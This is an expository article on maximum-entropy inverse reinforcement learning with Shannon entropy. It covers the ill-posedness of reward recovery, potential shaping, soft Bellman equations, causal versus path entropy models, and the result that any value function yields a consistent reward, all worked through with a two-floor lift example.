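# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with Shannon and Tsallis entropy

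## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and why is the problem ill-posed?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is maximising. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the reward. Maximum-entropy IRL methods assume that the agent also gains from randomness in its choices, which they measure with an entropy. Most use Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory, while a smaller literature uses a generalisation of it called Tsallis entropy.

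Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inverse reinforcement learning to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal controls reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. In the 1970s, economists took up similar questions about inferring utility functions from observed choices. Cao and colleagues also credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with observing that the problem is ill-posed because many different rewards explain the same behaviour, even when the observer knows that behaviour perfectly.

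### From reward to policy

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

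A child is playing in a lift that runs between two floors. Once a minute, the child presses one of two buttons. The green button takes the lift to the upper floor or keeps it there, and the red button does the same for the ground floor. The child enjoys the view from the upper floor, so the reward is 1 for each minute that begins there and 0 for each minute that begins on the ground floor, whichever button the child presses. The discount factor is 0.9.

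A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Its value V(s) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, and its Q-value Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over next states s'

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), summed over actions a

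Suppose the child always presses green. The upper floor then has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the ground floor, one minute further away, has value 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the ground floor, the Q-values are 9 for green and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for red. Upstairs, they are 10 for green and 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 for red. Green's Q-value is 0.9 higher on both floors, so always pressing green is optimal.

The occupancy measure describes the same policy by the discounted number of times that the agent visits each state-action pair. A child who starts on the ground floor presses green there once, with weight 1, and then presses green upstairs with total weight 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. (Some papers multiply by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to one.) Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, which is again the value of the ground floor. For a fixed occupancy measure, expected return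 is therefore linear in the reward, and much of the theory of IRL uses this fact.

Everything so far derives a policy from a reward, which is the forward problem. The inverse problem is to recover the reward r from the policy, usually with the transition probabilities and the discount factor known.

### What the reward is for

Someone who only wants to copy the agent doesn't need its true reward. A policy that matches the agent's is enough, even if it comes from a wrong reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this fact. Its algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, although it may never recover that reward.

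Prediction is harder when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of econometric models to explain why. People choose their decision rules as best responses to their circumstances, so a change in economic policy changes those rules too, and a model fitted to the old behaviour stops working. A forecaster needs to know what stays fixed when circumstances change, and in an MDP the natural candidate is the reward.

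Suppose a second observer of the child in the lift suggests that the child dislikes the red button and doesn't care about the view. The reward is then −0.9 for each press of red and 0 for everything else. A child with this reward also always presses green, so we can't tell the two rewards apart by watching the child in the original lift. But if an electrician swaps the wires so that red leads up and green leads down, a child who likes the view will switch to red, while a child who dislikes red will keep pressing green and stay on the ground floor.

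Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Let f(r) be the data that a reward r produces, and g(r) what we want to compute from r. The data are sufficient for computing g if any two rewards with f(r₁) = f(r₂) also have g(r₁) = g(r₂). The data from the old lift are sufficient when g is the child's policy in that lift, but not when g is the policy after the rewiring. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mainly have in mind the case where the reward itself is of interest, because the aim is to understand what an observed person wants.

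### How little an optimal policy reveals

Suppose first that the agent maximises expected discounted reward with no entropy bonus. A constant reward then explains anything it does. If every action in every state gives reward c, every policy has expected return c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much. The observer can still propose a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action it was seen to take and 0 otherwise, which makes any observed deterministic policy the unique optimum. Cao and colleagues give a looser version of this example, with any positive reward for the observed action in each state, but it can fail when the reward is much larger in some states than in others. Suppose a child always presses red, and the proposed reward is 1 for pressing red on the ground floor and 100 for pressing red upstairs. Always pressing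 red is then no longer optimal, because the child can get more reward by pressing green to go upstairs and pressing red there.

The general situation appears in Ng and Russell (2000), whose *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Take rewards R(s) that depend only on the state, and label the actions so that the agent takes a₁ everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action has a higher Q-value in any state. R(s) appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a lecture on the result, which leaves

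Σ P(s'|s,a₁) V(s') ≥ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') for every state s and action a.

The values are themselves linear in the reward. In matrix form V = R + γP₁V, where P₁ holds the transition probabilities under a₁, and so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Substituting this gives a system of linear inequalities in R:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Inequalities of this kind never have a unique solution, because multiplying all the rewards in a solution by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, gives another solution. For the child who always presses green, V(upper) = 10R(upper) and V(ground) = R(ground) + 9R(upper), so the inequalities reduce to R(upper) ≥ R(ground). The rewards for upper and ground could be 1 and 0, 100 and −3, or 5 and 5.

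Ng and Russell address this degeneracy with heuristics that use linear programming to choose a reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. In the lift, green is worth 0.9 × (R(upper) − R(ground)) more than red on either floor. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gap is widest when the reward is 1 upstairs and −1 on the ground floor. That choice is a reasonable convention, but rewards of 1 and 0 explain the child's behaviour equally well.

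### Potential shaping

One kind of ambiguity has a simple form and will survive almost everything that follows. Choose any function φ of the state and define a new reward

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + φ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) φ(s').

This is potential shaping, and φ is the potential. (Many papers write it with the opposite sign.) The agent receives φ(s) as it acts in a state and pays back, in expectation, the discounted potential of the state it reaches. The proof that behaviour doesn't change takes two lines:

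1. Along any path the added terms are φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁) + γφ(s₁) − γ²φ(s₂) + …, which telescopes to φ(s₀).
2. So Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + φ(s) under every policy: all the actions in a state gain the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was.

The two accounts of the child are related in this way. Let φ(ground) = −9 and φ(upper) = −10. On the ground floor, pressing green now gives a reward of 0 − 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, and pressing red gives 0 − 9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9. Upstairs, green gives 1 − 10 + 9 = 0 and red gives 1 − 10 + 8.1 = −0.9. The reward for being on the upper floor has become a penalty for pressing red. Cao and colleagues see the fundamental challenge of IRL as separating an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to later.

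A constant potential φ = c adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, so constant shifts are a special case of shaping. With n states, the potential has n free parameters, and constant shifts account for only one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes the invariance geometrically. Shaping moves the reward in a direction perpendicular to the set of possible occupancy measures, so the difference in performance between any two policies stays the same.

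The result goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who wanted to speed up a learning agent's training by giving it extra rewards. Their *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse, that without further knowledge of the MDP, any change to the reward other than shaping and scaling by a positive number can make the agent's policy suboptimal. An observer of one agent usually does know the transition probabilities, and for a single known MDP the set of rewards that fit an ordinary optimal policy is larger still. Suppose pressing red loses the child 0.9 on the ground floor but 5 upstairs. The child still always presses green, but no combination of shaping and scaling turns the earlier rewards into this one, because shaping preserves the gaps between Q-values and scaling preserves the ratio of those gaps.

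### Missing data and missing information

IRL involves two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from finite data. If an agent chooses at random, an observer has to estimate its policy, most simply by dividing the number of times the agent took action a in state s by the number of visits to s. Cao and colleagues note that this estimate converges to the true probability as long as the agent keeps returning to every state, and the transition probabilities can be estimated in the same way. If a child presses red on 29 of 100 visits, the estimated probability of 29% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. After 10,000 visits with the same proportion of red presses, the standard error is about 0.45 percentage points.

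The other kind remains even when the policy is known exactly. If two rewards produce the same policy, further observations of that policy cannot separate them. The reward is then at best identifiable up to a class, meaning that the observer can only say which group of rewards contains the true one. For example, if the child is an ordinary optimal agent and the observer knows that the child never randomises, one press on each floor reveals the entire policy, and further observation adds no information.

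This is why much of the theory assumes that the observer already knows the policy. Cao and colleagues treat estimating the policy and using it to recover the reward as separate tasks. If the reward cannot be recovered even from the exact policy, no data set of demonstrations will be enough. A proof that it can be recovered does not guarantee recovery in practice, because real observers have only a finite set of demonstrations, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress.

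### What an entropy bonus adds

An ordinary optimal agent's behaviour shows only which action is best, not by how much. Suppose the agent also receives a bonus at every step, equal to the Shannon entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ p log p, multiplied by a temperature λ. The entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The optimal policy is now unique and gives every action some probability. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their Q-values, which now include future bonuses, divided by λ. An observer who knows λ can therefore calculate this difference from the action probabilities. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the rewards discussed so far lead to the following behaviour.

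| Reward | Optimal policy without the bonus | Presses of red, ground floor | Presses of red, upper floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everything | Any policy | 50% | 50% |
| 1 per minute upstairs | Always green | 29% | 29% |
| −0.9 per press of red | Always green | 29% | 29% |
| −0.9 for red on the ground floor, −5 for red upstairs | Always green | 38% | 1% |

The constant reward no longer fits all behavior, because it now predicts only an even split between the buttons. The uneven dislike of red also makes a distinct prediction. Its 38% on the ground floor comes from the future entropy bonuses. A child who goes up will hardly ever press red there because the penalty is so large, and so collects less entropy upstairs, which makes going up less attractive.

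The second and third rows are still identical. The bonus depends on the policy, not the reward, so the sum telescopes as before. Even if we knew exactly how often the child presses each button, we could not determine whether the child likes the upper floor or dislikes red.

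## Why does an agent rewarded for entropy choose actions by a softmax of its Q-values?

An agent with an entropy bonus chooses its policy π to maximise

E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + λH(π(·|s_t)) ) ], summed over time steps t,

where H(π(·|s)) is the Shannon entropy of its action probabilities in state s. V(s) now stands for the most that the agent can expect from state s onwards, bonuses included. The Q-value keeps its earlier form, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), so it contains all future bonuses but not the current one. The current bonus depends on all the action probabilities in s and cannot belong to any single action.

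### The best action probabilities in one state

Suppose the agent already knows the value of every state that it could reach next. It then only has to choose probabilities p(a) for the current state, and it wants to maximise

Σ p(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σ p(a) log p(a), subject to Σ p(a) = 1.

The Q-values favour putting all the probability on the best action, while the entropy favours spreading it out. Let μ be the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero gives

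Q(s,a) − λ log p(a) − λ − μ = 0.

Solving for p(a) gives exp(Q(s,a)/λ) times a factor that is the same for every action. The probabilities must sum to one, which fixes that factor:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), summed over actions b.

The optimal policy is the softmax of the Q-values. It gives every action positive probability because the slope of −p log p becomes infinite as p approaches zero, so giving even a terrible action a tiny probability raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the expected reward. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique.

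Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives the value of the state. The Q-values cancel, leaving

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

and the policy takes the compact form π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). The equations for Q and V together are the soft Bellman equations. They replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth version of it, which is never below the largest Q-value and never more than λ log n above it when there are n actions.

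### Solving for the values

V appears on both sides of these equations because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. Soft value iteration starts from any guess for V, computes Q from it, computes a new V from Q, and repeats.

This converges because each sweep brings any two guesses for V closer together. If the guesses differ by at most d in any state, the Q-values computed from them differ by at most γd, because the discount factor γ multiplies V. Raising every Q-value in a state by some amount raises λ log Σ exp(Q/λ) by the same amount, and raising only some of them raises it by less. The new values therefore also differ by at most γd. A sweep does not change the true V, so the distance from any guess to the true V shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. The solution is unique for the same reason.

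Now suppose the lift has a better view from the upper floor. The states are A, the lower floor, and B, the upper floor. The two actions, stay and switch, always work. Each step that begins in A earns a reward of 0, and each step that begins in B earns 1.54. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

An agent in B can reach the same two states as an agent in A and earns 1.54 more, so V(B) − V(A) = 1.54. The Q-value of heading for B is therefore 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.386 higher than that of heading for A. Since e^1.386 is about 4, the agent chooses B four times as often as A, which is a probability of 0.8. The equation for A becomes V(A) = 0.9V(A) + log(1 + 4), which gives V(A) ≈ 16.09 and V(B) ≈ 17.63.

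| State | Q(stay) | Q(switch) | V | Probability of stay | Probability of switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.48 | 15.87 | 16.09 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 17.41 | 16.02 | 17.63 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An ordinary optimal agent that starts in A always heads for B and collects 13.86 in reward. The agent rewarded for entropy collects 11.09, but its entropy of 0.50 per step adds a bonus of 5.00.

The policy depends only on the differences between values. If soft value iteration starts from zero, the difference between V(A) and V(B) is correct after one sweep, and so are the action probabilities computed from it. The values themselves take 71 sweeps to come within 0.01 of their correct values.

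### Small and large temperatures

Dividing the objective by the temperature λ doesn't change which policy is best, so only the ratio of reward to λ matters. In the example, the odds of heading for B are exp(1.386/λ) to 1, which is about a million to 1 at λ = 0.1, 16 to 1 at λ = 0.5, and 1.15 to 1 at λ = 10. As λ goes to zero, the soft Bellman equations become the ordinary ones and the agent takes only the best action.

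Cao and colleagues note that when every state in an MDP has the same set of actions, the action probabilities approach equality as λ grows. If some states have more actions than others, an agent with a very large λ will instead prefer actions that lead to the states with more actions, where it can collect more entropy.

### Maximum entropy as a rule for the observer

Few people want randomness for its own sake, so the model needs justification. The original argument for it in machine learning is based on what the observer doesn't know.

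The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum θ·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a vector of features of each state and action, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and the weights θ are unknown. A policy whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Many policies can match these totals, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose between them using a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, an observer should choose the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits the known facts, because any other adds assumptions that the facts don't support.

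The 2008 paper applies this principle to the distribution over whole paths through the MDP. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) applies it to the policy by maximising the causal entropy, which is the sum of the entropy of each action given only what the agent has seen by then. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) develops the idea for any setting in which information arrives over time.

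Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a reward comes out of this. Attach a vector of Lagrange multipliers θ to the requirement that the features match, and the quantity to maximise becomes

causal entropy + θ·(expected features of the policy − expected features of the demonstrator).

The demonstrator's features don't depend on the policy, so for a fixed θ the problem is the same as for an agent with reward θ·φ(s,a) and λ = 1, and its solution is the softmax policy. The multipliers are the reward weights, and an estimation algorithm adjusts them until the features match. Gleave and Toyer derive this for a finite number of steps. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, extend the framework to discounted problems with infinitely many steps.

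Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove a guarantee for prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability to each possible next action, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that occurs. If the agent's true policy can be any policy with the right feature totals, the forecaster minimizes its worst-case expected penalty by using the maximum causal entropy policy.

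This argument is a good reason to predict with a softmax but a weaker reason to believe that θ describes what the agent wants, because it doesn't assume that the agent has a reward, and the weights depend on which features the observer chose. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) likewise presents the method as a search for the least biased explanation of the data rather than a direct estimate of the reward.

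### Hidden shocks to utility

Economists reached the same formulas through dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, the agent sees a private shock to the utility of each action in every period and takes the action with the highest total utility. Its choices aren't random, but they look random to the observer, who can't see the shocks. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, trace this literature to John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, which is still the field's standard test problem.

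Suppose the shock to action a is λε(a), where the ε(a) are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The softmax follows in four steps:

1. If ε follows this distribution, exp(−ε) behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, once a minute on average.
2. The action with the highest Q(s,a) + λε(a) is also the one with the lowest exp(−Q(s,a)/λ) × exp(−ε(a)). This is the waiting time for an alarm with rate exp(Q(s,a)/λ).
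3. When several independent alarms are running, the chance that a particular one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. That ratio is the softmax.
4. The first alarm of any kind arrives at the summed rate. From this it follows that the best option has an expected total of λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), plus a constant that disappears if the shocks have mean zero.

V therefore obeys the soft Bellman equation if each period's shocks are independent of earlier ones and affect the next state only through the chosen action. Kang and colleagues credit Stefano Ermon and colleagues with identifying the equivalence in 2015. Econometricians had already been studying the inverse problem. In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed how to infer differences in value from choice probabilities. In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar turned the idea into a formal identification result, which Cao and colleagues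 later rediscovered for entropy-regularised agents.

In this model, the entropy bonus is the average shock to the action that the agent takes. When the agent in the example goes to A, the shock in favour of that action averages 1.61, because only a large shock could make A the better choice. When it goes to B, the average is 0.22. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.50, which is the entropy of the policy. The agent benefits from having options because one of them may be unusually attractive in a given period, not because it values randomness itself. However, the result depends on the shocks having a Gumbel distribution. Normally distributed shocks would lead to different choice probabilities, and the equation for V would no longer hold if shocks persisted from one period to the next.

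### Mistakes and the cost of precision

Randomness can also represent error. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way to treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Every demonstration then has nonzero probability under the model, so a single mistake doesn't rule out the true reward. Worse mistakes are also less likely. Heading for A is worse by 1.386 and happens a fifth of the time, while a mistake twice as bad would happen about once in 17 choices.

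This account of bounded rationality becomes more precise if we rewrite the bonus. With n actions,

λH(π) = λ log n − λ KL(π‖uniform),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from choosing uniformly at random. The agent receives a constant and pays a charge for departing from random choice, as someone with limited attention might.

The constant is harmless when every state has the same number of actions. But suppose one room has a single button and another has ten buttons that all do the same thing. With the entropy bonus, each step in the ten-button room is worth λ log 10, or about 2.3λ, more. That makes sense if each button has its own random shock to the reward, but not if the randomness comes from the agent's mistakes. An agent penalized only for precision values the two rooms equally. The bounded-rationality argument therefore supports the usual entropy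 bonus only when every state has the same number of actions.

### When the path model and causal entropy agree

The 2008 and 2010 formulations lead to different models in general. For a deterministic MDP, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 model gives each path the probability

P(path) = exp(total reward along the path) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If there is also no discounting, this is exactly how a soft-optimal agent behaves. Take λ = 1 and a fixed number of steps, so that V also depends on the time t. The soft-optimal policy then satisfies

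log π(a_t|s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t).

Adding this up along a path gives the path's log probability. Each V between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, and V is zero at the end. This leaves the total reward minus V_0(s_0), so Z = exp(V_0(s_0)).

The agreement also makes sense in terms of entropy, because in a deterministic environment all of a path's entropy comes from the agent's choices. In other environments, random transitions add entropy too. Discounting breaks the agreement because the V terms no longer cancel. If the path formula uses discounted reward, later rewards count for less, so the agent's choices become more random over time.

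Cao and colleagues conclude that the path model treats the agent as myopic. They compare its formula, factor by factor, with the path probabilities of a soft-optimal agent and infer that the model implicitly assumes π(a|s) ∝ exp(r(s,a)), which ignores future rewards. Kang and colleagues also use the word "myopic" when they discuss adversarial training methods based on the path model.

In the deterministic, undiscounted case, the telescoping sum shows that the agent takes later rewards into account. The V terms cancel over the whole path but remain in each individual choice. Suppose the agent starts in A and takes two steps. Each of the two paths that begin with "stay" has a total reward of 0 and a weight of 1, and each of the two that begin with "switch" has a total reward of 1.54 and a weight of e^1.54 = 4.66. The agent therefore switches first with probability 82%. A myopic agent would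 switch half the time, because both actions have the same immediate reward in A.

Cao and colleagues are right that the path model is compatible with a myopic agent, though it does not imply one. A myopic agent with reward log π(a|s) would produce the same paths as the far-sighted agent, with a value of zero in every state. The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, so an unrestricted estimation method might return either. In their appendix, Cao and colleagues accept that the model is also consistent with an entropy-regularised agent when transitions are deterministic.

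### What changes when outcomes are uncertain

Suppose a child can press one of two buttons, once. The working button gives a prize worth 2. The broken button gives a prize worth 4 or a loss of 4 with equal probability, so it is worth 0 on average. With λ = 1, the models' predictions differ greatly.

| Model | Probability of pressing the broken button |
|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy (2010) | 12% |
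| Reward plus the entropy of the whole path | 21% |
| 2008 path model, exact form | 44% |
| 2008 path model, practical approximation | 79% |

The causal entropy model compares the averages, 0 and 2, so the odds are e^2 to 1 in favour of the working button. Maximising the entropy of the whole path also counts the broken button's randomness as if it were the child's, which adds log 2 = 0.69 to the value of pressing that button. Gleave and Toyer warn that this biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes.

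Ziebart and colleagues handled chance differently in 2008. They imagined that the outcome of every possible action was settled in advance, applied the path formula to each possible set of outcomes, and averaged the results. The formula gives the broken button a probability of 88% if it would win and 0.2% if it would lose. The average, 44%, is the probability that a child who knew the outcome beforehand would press it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey objected to using future information this way because a future state can't influence an earlier action. The word "causal" refers to this restriction.

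The exact form is usually too hard to compute, so Ziebart and colleagues assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same however the random outcomes turn out. The weight of a path is then the product of its transition probabilities and exp(reward). For the broken button, the weights add up to ½e^4 + ½e^−4 = 27.3, against e^2 = 7.4 for the working one. The approximation values an uncertain next state at log E[exp V(s')] instead of E[V(s')], so the best outcomes dominate. Gleave and Toyer explain the effect as a "log cost": the agent acts as if it could choose a lucky outcome in return for a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability. Here, the penalty for choosing the outcome with reward 4 is only 0.69.

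*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) interprets the approximation as the path distribution that stays closest to the environment's dynamics while matching the features. It can still be far from those dynamics. Among the paths that begin with the broken button, the approximation gives 99.97% of the probability to the prize, although the true chance is 50%. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the 2008 method's treatment of stochastic environments among its main theoretical drawbacks. The problem doesn't arise for drivers on a road network, where a turn reliably leads to the next street.

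### Soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents

A Boltzmann-rational agent also chooses by a softmax, but it uses the Q-values of an ordinary optimal agent, which contain no entropy bonuses. It makes random errors, yet it evaluates each action as if it will act optimally afterwards. A soft-optimal agent expects its future choices to be random and treats that randomness as a benefit. Skalse and Abate analyse the two as separate behavioural models and find different consequences when an observer assumes the wrong one.

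Both models predict the same choices in the example with A and B. The agent collects the same future entropy whichever state it goes to, so the gap between the Q-values is 1.386 in both. The models predict different choices for the child who loses 0.9 by pressing red on the ground floor and 5 by pressing red upstairs. The soft-optimal child presses red on 38% of visits to the ground floor, while a Boltzmann-rational child, who ignores future entropy, presses it on only 29%.

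Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two places, where two of the routes begin with the same road. Their path model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. This model would give the routes different probabilities on the return journey.

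Ziebart and colleagues also compared the models on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The path model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the true route's distance in 53.0% of the test trips, compared with 50.4% for the Boltzmann-rational model. The average log probability of the drivers' actual routes was −6.85 under the path model and −7.91 under the Boltzmann-rational model. They fitted the path model over a restricted set of reasonably good routes, which may explain part of the gap in log probability.

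Counting routes separately isn't always sensible either. If two routes differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most drivers would probably consider them one route. A soft-optimal model still counts them as two, so a more detailed map can change the model's predictions even though the drivers and the roads are the same.

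## Which rewards are consistent with an observed softmax policy?

Suppose an observer knows a soft-optimal agent's policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the temperature λ. Only the reward is unknown. The policy has the form π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), so taking logarithms gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Q(s,a) equals r(s,a) + γE[V(s')], where E[V(s')] is the average value of the next state after action a in state s. Substituting this and rearranging gives

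r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The observer can calculate the first term but not the other two, because V depends on the unknown reward. It would help if only a few functions V were compatible with the policy. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues rules this out. Take any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then has that policy as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function:

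r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

The observer can therefore choose v freely, and each choice leads to a different explanation of the same behaviour.

### Why every value function works

The rearrangement above shows that a given policy and value function allow at most one reward. It remains to check that the reward built from an arbitrary v has v as its value function. Writing V* for the value function that this reward produces, Cao and colleagues prove that V* = v as follows.

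1. Put the reward into the soft Bellman equation for V*. The term v(s) is the same for every action, so it comes out of the logarithm: V*(s) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[V*(s') − v(s')]/λ).
2. Write g(s) = (V*(s) − v(s))/λ for the discrepancy. The equation becomes exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).
3. Look at the state where g is smallest. By Jensen's inequality, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The right-hand side is therefore at least exp(γ × the average of g over next states), and that average is at least min g. So min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative.
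4. Now look at the state where g is largest. Jensen's inequality, applied to the average over next states, gives exp(γE[g(s')]) ≤ E[exp(γg(s'))], which is at most exp(γ max g). So max g ≤ γ max g, and max g cannot be positive.

The discrepancy is therefore zero in every state. With V* = v, the formula for the softmax policy gives back π, which completes the proof.

A quicker proof uses the fact that the soft Bellman equations have only one solution. If v is the value function, then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), so λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s). The last logarithm is zero because the probabilities sum to one, so v solves the equations.

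### Two agents with the same policy

We return to the lift with the better view, where A is the lower floor, B is the upper floor, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. This time the observer doesn't know the reward and sees only that the agent heads for B with probability 0.8 from either floor. Here are the rewards for two choices of v.

| State | Action | Probability | Reward if v = 0 in both states | Reward if v(A) = 16.09 and v(B) = 17.63 |
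|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0 |
| A | switch | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |
| B | stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.54 |
| B | switch | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.54 |

The last column is the reward that generated the policy. It depends on the floor and not on the action, so an agent with this reward heads for B because being there is more rewarding. An agent with v = 0 instead gets a lower reward for heading for A than for heading for B, and it would choose the same way even if the lift stopped running after this step. On average, it loses 0.50 in reward per step and gains 0.50 in entropy bonus, so its future is worth exactly zero from either floor and doesn't affect its choices.

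The observer can't even conclude that the agent is better off in B. If v(A) = 5 and v(B) = 0, the rewards are −1.11 for staying in A, 4.78 for moving to B, −0.22 for staying in B and −6.11 for returning to A. This agent prefers being in A, but only because it can then receive 4.78 by moving to B.

### How much stays free

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer as the theorem. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| numbers. The policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves |S| degrees of freedom, one for each value v(s). The lift example has four rewards, two independent probabilities and two free values.

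Different value functions always give different rewards, so a count like this isn't misleading. Suppose two value functions differ by f(s), and let d be the largest absolute difference in any state. The rewards differ by f(s) − γE[f(s')]. In the state where the value functions differ most, this is at least (1 − γ)d in size, which is zero only if d is zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for root-mean-square differences, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. Because 1 − γ can be small, two agents with nearly identical rewards can have quite different value functions. In the lift example, adding 1 to every value changes the rewards by only 0.1.

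The difference f(s) − γE[f(s')] is potential shaping with f as the potential. Every reward that fits the policy is therefore a shaped version of λ log π(a|s), and using the agent's value function as f gives the agent's true reward. Conversely, shaping never changes a softmax policy, because it adds the same amount to every Q-value in a state, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) note.

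Cao and colleagues also demonstrate the ambiguity numerically. They generated a random reward and random transition probabilities for 10 states and 5 actions, and computed the soft-optimal policy for γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. Then they gave an optimisation algorithm the exact policy and transitions, so there was no sampling error, and had it search for a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy. This search has 60 unknowns (50 rewards and 10 values) but only 50 equations. Starting from six random guesses, the algorithm matched the policy with errors on the order of one in ten thousand but did not find the true reward.

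Rewards that also depend on the next state, written r(s,a,s'), have a further ambiguity. The reward affects Q(s,a) only through its average over next states, so any change that preserves this average leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a button that wins or loses 4 with equal probability is indistinguishable from a button that always gives 0. If an action can't lead to some state, the reward for that transition can be anything. Skalse and Abate prove that two such rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and changes that preserve this average. They find the same ambiguity for a Boltzmann-rational agent, even though its policy can differ from the soft-optimal one for the same reward.

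### What the policy does reveal

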